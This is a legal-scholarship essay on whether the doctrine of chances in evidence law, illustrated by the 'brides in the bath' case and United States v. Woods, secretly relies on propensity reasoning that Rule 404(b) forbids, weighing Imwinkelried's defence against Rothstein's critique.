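# Is the doctrine of chances character reasoning in disguise?

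## The ban on character evidence and the argument from repeated accidents

The doctrine of chances is an argument in the law of evidence. It applies when the same unusual misfortune has happened to one person more often than anyone would expect, and he claims to be innocent each time. For example, a man's three wives have each drowned in the bath, and he says each death was an accident. The prosecution argues that so many accidents of one kind are unlikely to happen to one innocent person, and asks the jury to conclude that the death he is charged with was not an accident.

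Courts that accept this argument ordinarily forbid prosecutors from arguing that the accused did bad things before and so probably did this one. Lawyers call evidence used that way character evidence. It is meant to show the jury what a person is like so that they will infer how he acted on a particular occasion. A prosecutor who relies on the doctrine of chances presents the same drownings but claims to be making a different argument, and scholars disagree about whether he is.

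### What Rule 404(b) forbids and permits

In the United States, the ban is in Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied. Rule 404(b)(1), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), bars a party from using a crime, wrong or act other than the one on trial to prove a person's character in order to show that the person acted in accordance with that character on a particular occasion. The ban therefore covers only a chain of two inferences, from the other act to a character and from that character to the conduct in question, and not every mention of an earlier crime.

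Part (2) allows the same evidence for other purposes, including proof of motive, plan, knowledge, identity, intent and lack of accident. Some of these purposes cause no difficulty. Bavli (2022), in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*, gives the example of a burglar who once got past a complicated security system. The earlier burglary shows that he knew how to defeat the system, and a jury can use that fact without forming any view of his morals.

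Intent is a harder case. Suppose police find cocaine in a man's briefcase, he denies that he meant to sell it, and the prosecutor offers evidence that he sold cocaine two years ago. Part (2) permits evidence offered to prove intent. But the old sale seems to bear on what he intended this time only because it suggests that he is a person who sells cocaine, and part (1) forbids that reasoning. "Lack of accident" raises the same puzzle. If a man's earlier violence shows that a later injury was no accident, it is unclear how it shows this except by suggesting that he is violent.

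Bavli argues that the two parts are consistent only if part (2) clarifies part (1) rather than making an exception to it. On his reading, other acts may be used to prove intent as long as the inference doesn't rely on character. If part (2) were an exception, it would defeat the ban, because a prosecutor could offer two old robberies to prove "identity" even if his only argument was that someone who has robbed before is likely to rob again. Many courts nevertheless call part (2) an exception and apply it as one.

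The drafters left judges to draw the line. Their note to the rule offers "no mechanical solution" and refers the judge to Rule 403, which allows him to exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The drafters defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2020, a prosecutor must also tell the defence in advance the permitted purpose of the evidence and the reasoning that supports it. An earlier draft of the amendment used the phrase "non-propensity purpose", propensity being a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, but the rules committee changed it to "permitted purpose", according to a report from U.S. Courts. The prosecutor must therefore set out his reasoning, but the rule does not expressly require that reasoning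 to be free of propensity.

These rulings matter a great deal. Capra and Richter (2018) observe in *Character Assassination* that prosecutors use Rule 404(b) every day to introduce evidence of other crimes, and the rule has produced more published opinions than any other subsection of the federal rules. A federal appeals court said in a 1972 passage quoted by Bavli that once a jury learns of earlier convictions, a guilty verdict is almost a formality, however carefully the judge instructs the jury.

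### The reasons for the ban

Imwinkelried (2021), in *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct*, finds a separate danger in each step of the forbidden inference. The first step, from past acts to character, requires jurors to ask what type of person the accused is. If they decide he is a bad person, they may convict him for his past even though the evidence leaves them in doubt about the charge. The second step, from character to conduct, requires jurors to use a trait to predict what he did, and they are likely to overestimate how well it predicts. Imwinkelried reads the psychological studies as mostly showing that general character is a poor guide to what someone will do on a given occasion and that the situation matters far more.

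Bavli illustrates both dangers with a man on trial for drug trafficking whom the police have arrested for trafficking five times in five years. A jury may think the arrests prove more about the present charge than they do. It may also accept less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it thinks wrongly convicting a man with such a record would do little harm.

Lawyers disagree about how poor a guide to conduct character is. Bavli takes it as well established that a person's other acts can be strong evidence, and points out that employers ask for references and homeowners for recommendations. In *People v. Zackowitz* (1930), Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, conceded that a quarrelsome man may well be more likely to start a quarrel. He based the ban on policy instead of logic, citing the "peril to the innocent". The drafters of the federal rules were more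 sceptical. To explain why they kept the ban in civil cases too, they quoted a California commission's opinion that character evidence is of "slight probative value" and tempts jurors to reward the good man and punish the bad one.

If Bavli and Cardozo are right about the value of character evidence, a fear of wrong verdicts cannot be the whole reason for excluding it. Rule 403 already lets a judge weigh the probative value of each piece of evidence against its risk of prejudice. Banning all character evidence in advance would make verdicts more accurate only if prejudice generally substantially outweighed probative value, and Bavli thinks that unlikely. He adds that the ban does not seem to loosen or tighten as knowledge about the consistency of human behaviour changes. He concludes that the ban also expresses the principle that courts should judge people for what they did and not for who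 they are, even if fewer verdicts are correct as a result. Imwinkelried connects the same principle with the Supreme Court's holding in *Robinson v. California* (1962) that a state may not make a person's status a crime.

How one should regard the doctrine of chances depends partly on which of these reasons for the ban one accepts. Someone who sees the ban purely as a guard against jurors' mistakes can tolerate an argument that relies on an inference about the accused's disposition, as long as jurors weigh it correctly. But even if they do, anyone who holds the principle still has a reason to object to the argument.

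### Three drownings and three shots

The most famous application of the doctrine is *R v Smith* (1915), the "brides in the bath" case. George Joseph Smith married at least eight times, and only the first marriage was legal, according to History Today's *Serial killer Smith convicted*. He used a succession of aliases and took the women's money. In July 1912 he was living at Herne Bay with Bessie Mundy, who had inherited about £2,500 and had made a will in his favour. A local doctor had twice been told that she had suffered fits. When he came again on the morning of 13 July, he established that she had died in her bath, certified a fit as the cause and saw no need for a post-mortem. A coroner's jury returned a verdict of misadventure. A few days later, Smith remarked to a woman at the house agent's that it was "a jolly good job" he had got Mundy to make a will, according to Brooke (2016), *The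 Brides in the Bath*.

Alice Burnham drowned in a bath at Blackpool in December 1913, and Margaret Lofty in a bath at Highgate, London, in December 1914. Both had gone through a marriage ceremony with Smith. The prosecution argued that he had persuaded all three women to make him their sole heir and that he was the first to discover each death. It said he had gained £2,800 from two of the deaths and stood to gain perhaps £700 from the third.

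The Crown tried Smith only for Mundy's murder, but the jury also heard about the deaths of Burnham and Lofty. According to Bavli, the jury could use those deaths to infer that Mundy's drowning was due to Smith's design and not to accident. English law did not let it reason that Smith was the kind of man who kills his wives and therefore probably killed this one. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British colonies, had stated that limit in *Makin v Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1894). The same judgment allowed other incidents to rebut a defence of accident. Summing up in Smith's trial, Justice Scrutton said there was no direct evidence of what happened in the bathroom. The jury could still act with reasonable certainty, he said, as the Press Association's *British and Foreign News* reported. It convicted Smith, and he was hanged on 13 August 1915.

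The other two drownings came after the one on trial. When Mundy died, no earlier wife of Smith's had drowned, so a verdict of misadventure was easier to accept than it would have been three years later. The case is also a less pure example of the argument from repeated accidents than its fame suggests, because the jury learned about wills and money as well as the number of drownings. Those details point towards a plan whatever one thinks about coincidence.

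John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence in the early twentieth century, gave a simpler example, which Imwinkelried quotes from the 1923 edition of Wigmore's treatise. A and B are out hunting. A bullet from B's gun whistles past A's head, and A is willing to believe that B aimed badly or tripped. Soon afterwards the same thing happens again. The third time, the bullet hits A, and A immediately infers, "as a probability, perhaps not a certainty", that B shot at him deliberately. Wigmore reasons that inadvertence could explain any one of the shots but becomes a less plausible explanation for all of them as their number grows. The example includes no information about B's temper or his past outside the hunt.

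American courts ignored Wigmore's argument for decades and began to adopt it only in the 1970s. Most American jurisdictions now follow some version of it, but the Utah Supreme Court abandoned it in *State v. Green* (2023), in an opinion by Chief Justice Durrant.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Repetition can support an inference when no one's bad character is at issue. In *Martin v Osborne* (1936), a High Court of Australia case, Horace Osborne was charged with driving an unlicensed commercial car between Ballarat and Melbourne. Officers had watched him carry passengers on the day of the alleged offence but had not seen anyone pay. They had also watched him and his car on the same route over the two previous days. The court held that evidence of the earlier trips was admissible, and a majority found the evidence sufficient, reasoning that a man may drive friends to another city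 once, but a regular run with luggage and pick-up points looks like a business. Justice Starke agreed that the evidence was admissible but dissented on its strength, because he thought friendship or a shared venture could still explain the trips.

In that case, Justice Dixon said that a court may not in general take account of people's "moral tendencies". He also said that the repetition of an occurrence is often the very reason for believing in some further fact. He gave the example of a barber with neglected implements, whose customer catches barber's itch, an infection of the beard. The customer may have caught it from the barber or somewhere else, but then two other regular customers are found to have caught it at about the same time.

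A little arithmetic shows what the news about the other customers does. The *prior odds* are the odds on a hypothesis before one counts the evidence in question. Suppose they are 1 to 4 that the barber's tools infected the first customer. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose that two further infections would turn up one time in ten if the tools were to blame, and one time in a thousand if the first customer caught his infection elsewhere. The ratio is then 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100. The rule for combining the two numbers is

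odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

which gives 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, that the tools were the cause.

The figures are invented, but the rule is general, and it explains why a striking coincidence sometimes should not convince people. If the barber had boiled his tools after every shave, the prior odds might be 1 to 10,000, and the same evidence would raise them only to 1 to 100. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) similarly define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the accepted explanation, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

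The two dangers behind the ban also differ in these terms. One is that a juror will overvalue character evidence, which means giving it too large a likelihood ratio. The other is that a juror will want to punish the accused for his past and, even with the right ratio, will convict at odds he would think too low for anyone else.

### The question in dispute

In the barber's shop the likelihood ratio is high because the same tools touched all three faces. Had each man gone to a different barber, the other two infections would be little evidence about the cause of the first. The tools link the incidents without any appeal to character. Three drownings make it very unlikely that all of them were accidents, but the jury in Smith's case had to decide about Mundy's in particular, so something had to connect her death with the two that followed. That link might have been a single scheme for getting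 money, or it might have been a standing readiness to kill women for what they owned, which would be a propensity.

Jurors who hear of three dead wives may well think Smith a murderous man and convict him for being one. Imwinkelried, who defends the doctrine, concedes that some jurors will ask what kind of person the accused is, even though the argument does not require them to. A judge can instruct them not to reason this way, or exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if he thinks the instruction will fail. Rothstein (2015), in *The doctrine of chances, brides of the bath*, raises an objection that neither measure meets. He holds that propensity is a necessary step in the inference the judge asks jurors to draw, and says his complaint is not about jurors who disobey.

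The question is whether a juror who never lets Smith's character count against him can infer from the deaths of Burnham and Lofty that Mundy's death was no accident. The juror can't do so if the inference depends at any point on Smith's having had a lasting tendency to do such things.

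## The view that improbability alone carries the inference

Edward Imwinkelried, an emeritus professor of law at the University of California, Davis, thinks that jurors can reason from the three drownings without attributing any lasting tendency to Smith. He supports the ban on character evidence, and *An Evidentiary Paradox* (2006) presents upholding the doctrine of chances as a way of defending that ban. *A Brief Essay Defending the Doctrine of Objective Chances* (2020) urges reformers to keep the ban and to improve how courts apply the doctrine instead of abolishing it. The word "objective" reflects his main claim that the inference comes from the improbability of the events and not from a view of the accused's character.

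### Two chains of inference

| | Character evidence | Doctrine of chances |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The accused committed other misdeeds | Similar incidents have happened to the accused |
| First inference | He has a bad character | There are too many for all of them to be accidents |
| Second inference | He acted in character on the charged occasion | One or more of them was not an accident |

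Imwinkelried uses "not an accident" in two senses. It can mean that someone caused a harm that could have had an innocent explanation, as when a wife drowns in the bath. It can also mean that the accused had a guilty state of mind in circumstances that look criminal whatever he was thinking. Suppose police stop a driver and find drugs in his car, and he says he didn't know they were there. The prosecutor then shows that officers found drugs in a car he was driving on two other occasions. Somebody presumably put the drugs there on purpose each time, so the dispute is about what the driver knew.

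A third use, which few American courts have approved, rests on the argument that many people are unlikely to independently make similar false accusations against one man. Prosecutors of the comedian Bill Cosby relied on the doctrine when they sought to call 19 other women as witnesses, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Imwinkelried Cited in ABC Report on Cosby Trial*.

Imwinkelried holds that the doctrine of chances doesn't require jurors to ask what type of person the accused is, or to predict from the answer what he did. In the first step, they only have to consider how often innocent drivers have drugs in their cars without knowing it. In the second, they decide whether the driver's account or the prosecutor's is more plausible. Judges in almost every American jurisdiction already encourage jurors to use their common sense and experience in this way. In *Criminal Minds*,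 Imwinkelried (2017) drafted an instruction for such a case. The judge would say that innocent people sometimes find themselves in suspicious circumstances, and would ask how likely an innocent person is to drive a car with cocaine in the trunk on two occasions.

Imwinkelried concludes that the doctrine considerably reduces the risk that jurors will convict a defendant for past misconduct and removes the risk of overvaluation. The claim about overvaluation goes too far. Even if jurors never think about character, and so can't overrate it as a guide to conduct, they can still overrate a coincidence. A juror who doesn't know how often smugglers hide drugs in strangers' cars may treat two discoveries of drugs in a defendant's car as far more damning than they are. Imwinkelried also complains that courts often let prosecutors rely on the doctrine without any evidence of how common the events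 are.

Imwinkelried uses two extreme cases to show that the accused's morals play no part in the argument. A prosecutor can't invoke the doctrine even against the serial killer Dahmer if its conditions are missing, but can invoke it against Mother Teresa if they are present, even after witnesses have given impressive and uncontradicted testimony to her good character. These examples show that nobody has to assume a bad character at the start, but jurors might still infer a disposition along the way.

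### Expected and actual frequency

The doctrine requires that the incidents be similar and that the accused have been involved in them more often than a typical innocent person would be.

Wigmore required similarity only in "gross features", though some judges insist on a much closer match. Some similarity is needed because events can amount to a coincidence only if they belong to one category. In *People v. Winkler* (2020), a man on trial in California for murdering his wife said that he had stabbed her in self-defence. Prosecutors offered evidence that his previous wife had died in a traffic accident under suspicious circumstances. The court refused to apply the doctrine because the women had died in such different ways. A wider category, such as violent deaths, would have included both wives, but it would not necessarily have helped the prosecution, because violent deaths are more common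 than stabbings.

To apply the frequency condition, the judge estimates how often a typical innocent person would suffer such a loss or end up in such circumstances, and compares that with how often it has happened to the accused. Sometimes common sense is enough. An innocent husband, for example, is extremely unlikely to lose more than one wife to drowning in the bath. In less obvious cases, Imwinkelried wants the prosecutor to produce data, for example from a public health agency. Such data usually include crimes as well as accidents, so they overstate how often the event happens to innocent people. He accepts this error because it favours the accused by raising the baseline that the accused's own figure has to exceed.

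Suppose that one in a thousand police stops of innocent drivers turns up drugs the driver knew nothing about. In ten stops of an innocent man, the expected number of such discoveries is 0.01, so three discoveries would be 300 times the expected number. If the stops are independent, the probability of three or more such discoveries is about one in eight million. But the stops are not independent if, for example, the man's brother borrows the car and leaves drugs in it. That one innocent cause could explain all three discoveries, and the true probability would be much higher.

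Imwinkelried compares this procedure to hypothesis testing in statistics. A statistician provisionally assumes that only chance is at work (the null hypothesis), works out what results to expect, and rejects the assumption if the actual results would be too improbable under it. Imwinkelried's model is *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court used such a test in a case about discrimination in jury selection. Suppose half of the people eligible for jury service in a county are Hispanic, but only 30 of the 100 people on its jury panels are. Without discrimination, one would expect about 50, and chance would produce 30 or fewer only about once in 25,000 times. The statistician infers bias from this gap, having started from an assumption of fairness rather than a belief that anyone is biased.

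Imwinkelried stresses that the judge must consider state of mind when estimating the baseline but not when counting the accused's incidents. The baseline is how often such incidents happen to innocent people, while the count includes every incident in the category, whatever its cause. A guilty state of mind is only a conclusion drawn from the gap between the two figures. If this is right, one can see that the gap needs explaining without any view about the accused's mind, let alone his character.

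Rejecting a null hypothesis falls well short of proving guilt, however. One in eight million is the probability of the discoveries if the driver was innocent each time, not the probability that he was innocent. It is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and jurors still need the numerator and the prior odds. Imwinkelried quotes a federal court's remark that people envy a man who wins the lottery once and investigate a man who wins it twice. The odds against any particular person winning twice are enormous, but so many people play that a few will do it honestly, and rigging a lottery is difficult. It is therefore sensible to investigate a double winner, but not to convict him on the strength of the two wins alone.

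### *United States v. Woods*

*United States v. Woods* (1973), the case that effectively brought the doctrine into American law, is a purer example than the brides in the bath because prosecutors had no real evidence of a motive. In the summer of 1969 Martha Woods, who lived on an army base in Maryland, took in Paul, a healthy baby of about five months, as a foster son she was expected to adopt. Between 4 and 20 August he gasped for breath and turned blue from lack of oxygen (cyanosis) five times. On each occasion, only Woods had had access to him, and hospital staff found no cause for the earlier attacks even after days of observation. After the fifth attack he fell into a coma, and he died on 21 September.

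Vincent DiMaio, the pathologist who performed the autopsy, told the jury he was 75 per cent certain that someone had smothered Paul. He attributed the other 25 per cent to the possibility of a disease unknown to medicine, and agreed that this was a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors therefore turned to Woods's history with other children. Winter (1973), writing for the majority on appeal in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Martha L. Woods, Appellant*, reported that since 1945, nine children in her custody or to whom she had access had suffered at least twenty episodes of cyanosis, and seven had died. The nine seem to include Paul, because the opinion lists only eight others, six of whom died.

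The dead included three of Woods's own babies, a niece, a nephew and a friend's child. Her adopted daughter Judy survived at least six episodes, all while she was alone with Woods, and had none after leaving her custody. A hereditary illness might explain the three babies' deaths, but it would not explain the episodes among the adopted and unrelated children.

The jury convicted Woods of first-degree murder, and the appeals court upheld the verdict two to one. Winter conceded that there was no legally sufficient proof of a crime against any single child, but he thought it very unlikely that so many infants in one woman's care would have such attacks unless she had done something to them. This is Imwinkelried's argument, although the opinion doesn't name the doctrine. Winter also thought the evidence fell within the accepted exceptions for lack of accident and for a distinctive method. But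 he preferred to rest the decision on a broader ground, weighing the strength of the evidence and the need for it against the risk of prejudice.

Imwinkelried points out that the court did not require data on how often cyanosis occurs in children. A proper baseline would also have had to account for the number of children Woods looked after in 25 years, because someone who cares for fifty children has more chances to see one fall ill than someone who cares for two.

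Judge Widener, who dissented, objected to the quality of the incidents themselves. A death certificate or an autopsy report attributed every earlier death to natural causes. Woods's nephew John Wise died in 1946, in a week when other children from the same household went to hospital with severe diphtheria, and an autopsy found that diphtheria had killed him. DiMaio's only reservation was that he would have preferred to examine the organs of the neck. Cases like this are a problem for Imwinkelried's method. He tells the judge to count every incident in the category, whatever the parties say about its cause, so the judge has no obvious reason to leave the boy out, even though a death that diphtheria fully explains is no evidence that anyone smothered Paul.

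Character also entered the majority's reasoning. In a footnote, Winter wrote that jurors might well recognise "a pitiable absence of some factor in defendant's personality" that allowed her to do such things repeatedly. He apparently meant that they would feel pity as well as anger, and so would be less likely to treat her unfairly. But a lasting personality defect that leads a woman to smother children is hard to distinguish from a propensity.

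### The limits Imwinkelried accepts

Imwinkelried would limit prosecutors' use of the doctrine. As early as 1990, in *The Use of Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct*, he warned of doctrines that threatened to engulf the ban. He would admit other incidents to prove intent only when the parties genuinely dispute intent. If the accused's whole defence is that he did not commit the act, and he formally accepts that whoever did it acted intentionally, the judge should exclude the other incidents.

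He would also exclude proof that another incident was intentional when the doctrine of chances is the prosecutor's only theory. Suppose a man is on trial for poisoning his wife, and the prosecutor can prove that he also deliberately poisoned an earlier wife, who died. The jury would hear about her death by poison, but the judge would ordinarily exclude the proof of intent under Rule 403. Comparing frequencies requires only the type of event, and the proof of intent tempts jurors to reason that the defendant did it before and so did it again.

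This limit follows from Imwinkelried's disagreement with the Oregon Supreme Court, which came close to holding in *State v. Skillicorn* (2021) that an incident counts only if the accused calls it an accident. Imwinkelried had once used similar language, but he now thinks this requirement would favour the guilty. An innocent person would truthfully call every incident an accident, making them all admissible, while a guilty person could keep them out by not making that claim.

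Excluding intent is consistent with Imwinkelried's theory, but it is a significant concession. In everyday reasoning, proof that the man poisoned his first wife makes the second death much more suspicious. Under the doctrine of chances, that proof contributes nothing and even weakens the argument, because once jurors know that one of the two deaths was murder, they can infer nothing about the other from the conclusion that at least one was not an accident. They would naturally infer that a man willing to poison one wife might be willing to poison another, which is character reasoning. The doctrine therefore works as Imwinkelried describes it only while jurors are in doubt about the other incidents.

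He also does not claim that a coincidence proves guilt. In the example of the drugs in the car, he says that courts treat the coincidence as "some evidence" of guilty knowledge. Evidence can be relevant without being enough by itself to send a case to the jury. *Woods* did not settle whether a coincidence could ever be enough. An older Vermont decision could be read as holding that other acts alone cannot prove that a crime took place, and Winter answered that the circumstances of Paul's death were independent evidence of one.

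DiMaio's 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. If a juror needs odds of, say, 19 to 1 to convict, the other children's histories had to have a likelihood ratio of only a little over 6. The trial judge did not let the jury hear DiMaio's testimony that those histories would remove his reasonable doubt.

That ratio has to concern Paul's death in particular, but Imwinkelried's second chain ends with the conclusion that one or more of the incidents was not an accident. The court in *People v. Mardlin*, a Michigan case about a series of fires, described the doctrine in the same terms. If jurors knew only that exactly one of the seven deaths in *Woods* was a killing, the chance that it was Paul's would be one in seven. More deaths might make jurors surer that there had been a killing, but would not help them conclude that Paul was the victim.

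Winter passed over this gap in a single sentence, concluding from the improbability of so many innocent incidents that "Paul and some or all of the other children" had died at Woods's hands. The frequency of the incidents supports "some or all", but it doesn't by itself justify naming Paul. DiMaio's opinion concerned Paul specifically but left a reasonable doubt. The other children's histories could remove that doubt only if something linked them to Paul's death, and no step in Imwinkelried's chain identifies that link. The legal scholar Sean Sullivan has tried to complete the inference with a theory of probability that doesn't rely on propensity, while Rothstein maintains that any acceptable version of the doctrine must rely on it.

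## The view that the inference always passes through propensity

Paul Rothstein, a law professor at Georgetown University, first set out his objection in *Intellectual Coherence in an Evidence Code* (1995), which criticizes the drafting of the Federal Rules of Evidence. He uses Rule 404(b) as an example of a rule whose contradictory commands leave a trial judge free to rule either way. Rothstein thinks jurors rely on propensity even when they reason from the doctrine of chances. The doctrine had seemed to resolve the contradiction because it purported to explain how jurors could learn from other crimes without relying on propensity.

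### Why a guilty person is likelier to be accused again

Suppose a man is on trial for shoplifting, and three other shops have accused him of the same thing. None of the accusations is convincing by itself. A prosecutor who relies on the doctrine of chances argues that an innocent man is very unlikely to be accused four times.

But four accusations are unusual for anyone, and an unusual event counts against innocence only if it is more probable given guilt than given innocence. The jury therefore needs a reason to think that a man who committed the theft on trial is more likely to have faced the other three accusations than a man who didn't. The natural reason is that people who steal from shops tend to do it more than once. If he stole this time, he probably stole on some of the other occasions too, and thieves are accused more often than honest shoppers.

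Without that tendency, whether a man stole on one occasion would have no bearing on whether he stole on any other. A man guilty of the fourth theft would be no more likely than an innocent man to have stolen before, or to have been accused of it. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the earlier accusations would not change the odds of his guilt.

The same reasoning applies to the brides in the bath. Three of one man's wives are extremely unlikely to drown by accident, but very few men murder three wives either. Murder seems a much better explanation because people assume that a man who has drowned one wife is far more likely than other men to drown another. Without that assumption, or some other connection between the deaths, three murders might be as hard to believe as three accidents. Imwinkelried's comparison of expected and actual frequencies doesn't show this because it covers only how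 often such things happen to innocent people, whereas jurors rely on propensity when they consider how often one man murders several wives.

Rothstein and Coleman (2024), in *Prior Racist Acts and the Character Evidence Ban in Hate Crime Prosecutions*, restate the argument using Kaleb, who is accused of murdering a business rival with his car. The prosecutor has evidence that Kaleb may have killed an earlier rival in the same way. Jurors following the doctrine would ask how likely Kaleb is, given the earlier death, to be innocent of the present killing and how likely he is to be guilty. Rothstein and Coleman expect that jurors without empirical evidence would answer with propensity-type reasoning.

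The answers to their two questions must add up to one, so comparing them only shows whether guilt is more likely than not, which depends on all the evidence in the case. To learn what the earlier death adds, jurors would instead have to ask how probable such a death was if Kaleb killed the second rival, and how probable it was if he didn't. This correction strengthens the objection. Even with good data, the inference would still pass through propensity, because answering the first of these questions would require figures on how often people who kill one rival also kill another.

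In his 2015 reply to Sean Sullivan, Rothstein insisted that this is a point about logic. Imwinkelried's draft instruction for drug cases asks jurors how likely an innocent person is to drive a car with cocaine in the trunk on two occasions. A juror who followed it exactly, without thinking about the driver's morals, would estimate a very low probability. To use that estimate against him, she would also need to estimate how likely a guilty driver is to be found with cocaine twice. She would presumably put that probability higher because smugglers smuggle repeatedly. Clearer instructions would not help her avoid this step.

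Rothstein and Coleman quote Myrna Raeder, an evidence scholar who in 1996 called the point "difficult to respond to". They also report that the chair of the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules cited the doctrine as an example of a permitted purpose that is "bound up" with propensity. Their own wording is more cautious than Rothstein's was in 2015. They write that it is unclear whether the doctrine fully eliminates propensity-type reasoning, and that the answer may depend on how one defines propensity. Rothstein has allowed that the propensity involved may not be the kind the ban is meant to exclude.

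### Explanations that involve no disposition

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that evidence against chance supports every explanation other than chance, and that some of these explanations involve no disposition. Examples are a brother who leaves drugs in a borrowed car, a hereditary illness, and a single scheme for getting money.

The case of Kathleen Folbigg, an Australian whose four young children died one after another, shows what can go wrong when people overlook such rival explanations. A submission on her behalf, published by injustice.law, argues that experts, prosecutors and judges treated the case as a choice between four deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) and four murders. Only two of the deaths, Caleb's and Sarah's, had been attributed to SIDS, and at her trial there were identifiable causes for Patrick's and Laura's. The submission also argues that the four deaths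 need not have had a single cause, whether a shared genetic mutation or suffocation. An appeal court quashed Folbigg's convictions in 2023.

This reply shows that jurors can reject chance without attributing a propensity to anyone. It is less useful to a prosecutor, who must also persuade them that the accused is guilty. Jurors who reject chance could still attribute the events to an inherited disease or a careless brother, and either explanation would clear him. To convict him without relying on propensity, the prosecutor needs another way to link him to the crime.

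Marshall (2005), in *The Character of Discrimination Law*, describes three such links. The first is experience. A man who severely injured his stepson six weeks before beating him to death cannot easily claim he didn't know such a beating was dangerous. The second is a plan, since someone who has prepared a series of crimes must have intended them. The third is a relationship with a particular person, as when a defendant has repeatedly attacked the same victim. In Marshall's view, a link of this kind is legitimate if it rests on general assumptions about how people think and not on the defendant's traits.

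A plan is the most promising of these for someone defending the doctrine of chances, but Marshall says the party alleging it must have some ground for believing in it besides the acts themselves, because the plan has to come before the acts. She cites a warning from Imwinkelried's own treatise that courts arguably let in propensity evidence when they infer a plan merely from the similarity of the crimes. The wills and the money provided a separate ground in Smith's case, but the prosecutors in *Woods* had nothing comparable.

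Courts do not always insist on this condition. In *Jones v. State*, a 1964 Texas case that Rothstein and Coleman discuss, a woman was accused of rubbing against a man to pick his pocket. The court admitted evidence that she had robbed other men in the same way because it found that the thefts showed a common plan. Rothstein and Coleman nevertheless say that both this case and the brides in the bath case require propensity reasoning. They note that lawyers often use "plan" to mean a blueprint used repeatedly, as well as an overarching scheme formed at one time. Repeated use of a blueprint is hard to distinguish from a habit of committing one sort of crime.

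An argument from experience can also depend on propensity. In *Hammann v. Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co.* (1980), Bruce Hammann made an insurance claim for a barn that he said lightning had set on fire. The insurer had evidence that someone had used an accelerant. At least six other fires had broken out on land Hammann owned, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the four that had led to insurance payments, but only as evidence of motive. Anyone with an insurance policy knows that the insurer pays out after a fire, so it adds little to argue that those payments taught Hammann that fires are profitable. The four fires made arson much more plausible only if jurors suspected that he had started some of them, and was therefore someone who would burn his property for money.

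Rothstein's argument therefore shows that repetition by itself cannot incriminate the accused, and that jurors will usually have to rely on a tendency to repeat when the prosecutor has no separate evidence of a plan, a relationship or the like. It doesn't show that every inference from repeated incidents depends on propensity. Bavli takes a similarly moderate position, that such evidence is best understood as character evidence but doesn't always have to be.

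### Statistics about an employer

Marshall writes mainly about workplace discrimination, where plaintiffs often rely on statistics. This matters to the dispute because Imwinkelried models the doctrine of chances on the statistical test for discrimination that the Supreme Court used in *Castaneda v. Partida*. If such tests depend on propensity, the comparison doesn't help him.

In the typical suit Marshall considers, an employee says he lost his job because of his race, sex or age, and the employer gives an innocent reason. Bernard Abrams, for example, was 59 when the lighting company Lightolier dismissed him and replaced him with a man of about 40. The company blamed his handling of a freight contract. Abrams relied on his supervisor's remarks about age and mistreatment of other older employees, and he won. The appeal court upheld the verdict without mentioning Rule 404.

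Statistics can serve the same purpose as the supervisor's remarks. A plaintiff might show that the employer has hired far fewer women than expected, and argue that chance is an unlikely explanation. Marshall objects that this evidence bears on the decision about the plaintiff only if the employer has an "enduring propensity" to discriminate. She imagines an employer who has rejected a thousand applicants in a row for discriminatory reasons. It is logically possible that the employer will treat the next applicant fairly, but people find this very hard to believe because they assume that the employer's character has stayed the same. Without that assumption, she argues, the thousand rejections give no reason to think this employer more likely than any other to discriminate next time.

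Her example favors the plaintiff by assuming that the earlier rejections were discriminatory. Real statistics seldom prove that any single decision was discriminatory, so jurors have to infer discrimination from the disparity before they can infer anything about the plaintiff. Marshall therefore considers the statistical argument even less persuasive than the doctrine of chances, which she says relies on the same kind of inference.

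Defenders have a good reply when the dispute is about a whole practice. *Castaneda* concerned how a county selected its jurors over several years, so the court didn't have to work out why any one person had been left off a list. In employment law, a plaintiff can also allege a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. Marshall thinks the conflict with Rule 404 returns as soon as the plaintiff uses statistics to prove the pattern. That seems too strict. If the question is whether the employer discriminated in a large number of decisions, the figures for those decisions are evidence about the conduct in dispute, and nobody has to infer a character from some acts and then another act from that character.

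A criminal trial is usually more like Abrams's suit. The Crown charged Smith with murdering Bessie Mundy, not with a practice of drowning wives, so *Castaneda* does not justify inferring from the three drownings that he murdered her.

Employers also differ from individual defendants because a disparity in a large company may result from a hiring policy that applied to everyone, including the plaintiff. The policy then links the decisions, so jurors don't need to attribute a lasting prejudice to any manager. Marshall accepts other uses of statistics too. If an employer says it dismissed a man for poor work, but figures show that he did as well as his colleagues, the figures cast doubt on its explanation without any inference about propensity.

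David Sonenshein makes the same complaint about drug prosecutions in *The Misuse of Rule 404(b) on the Issue of Intent*. Courts routinely admit a defendant's history with drugs to prove that he intended to deal drugs this time. Sonenshein quotes a writer who says of this practice, "There is no propensity-free chain." Imwinkelried could fairly answer that many of these cases don't involve the doctrine of chances. One old drug sale is not an improbable coincidence, and courts that admit it to prove intent are ignoring the conditions Imwinkelried sets.

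### Coincidence evidence in Australia

Australian law has one rule for evidence of a person's tendencies, section 97 of the uniform Evidence Acts, and another for arguments from improbability, section 98. As quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Coincidence evidence*, section 98 applies when a party relies on the improbability of two or more related events occurring together by coincidence to prove that a person did an act or had a state of mind. The party must give reasonable notice, and the court must think that the evidence has significant probative value.

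In a 2013 article on the legacy of *Makin*, the Australian legal scholar Annie Cossins criticizes coincidence evidence on grounds similar to Rothstein's. The article's subtitle refers to "legal fictions" and "circular reasoning". John and Sarah Makin, whose case reached the Privy Council as *Makin v Attorney General for New South Wales*, took in infants for a fee. They were tried for murdering one of these infants, and the jury also heard that police had found the bodies of other infants.

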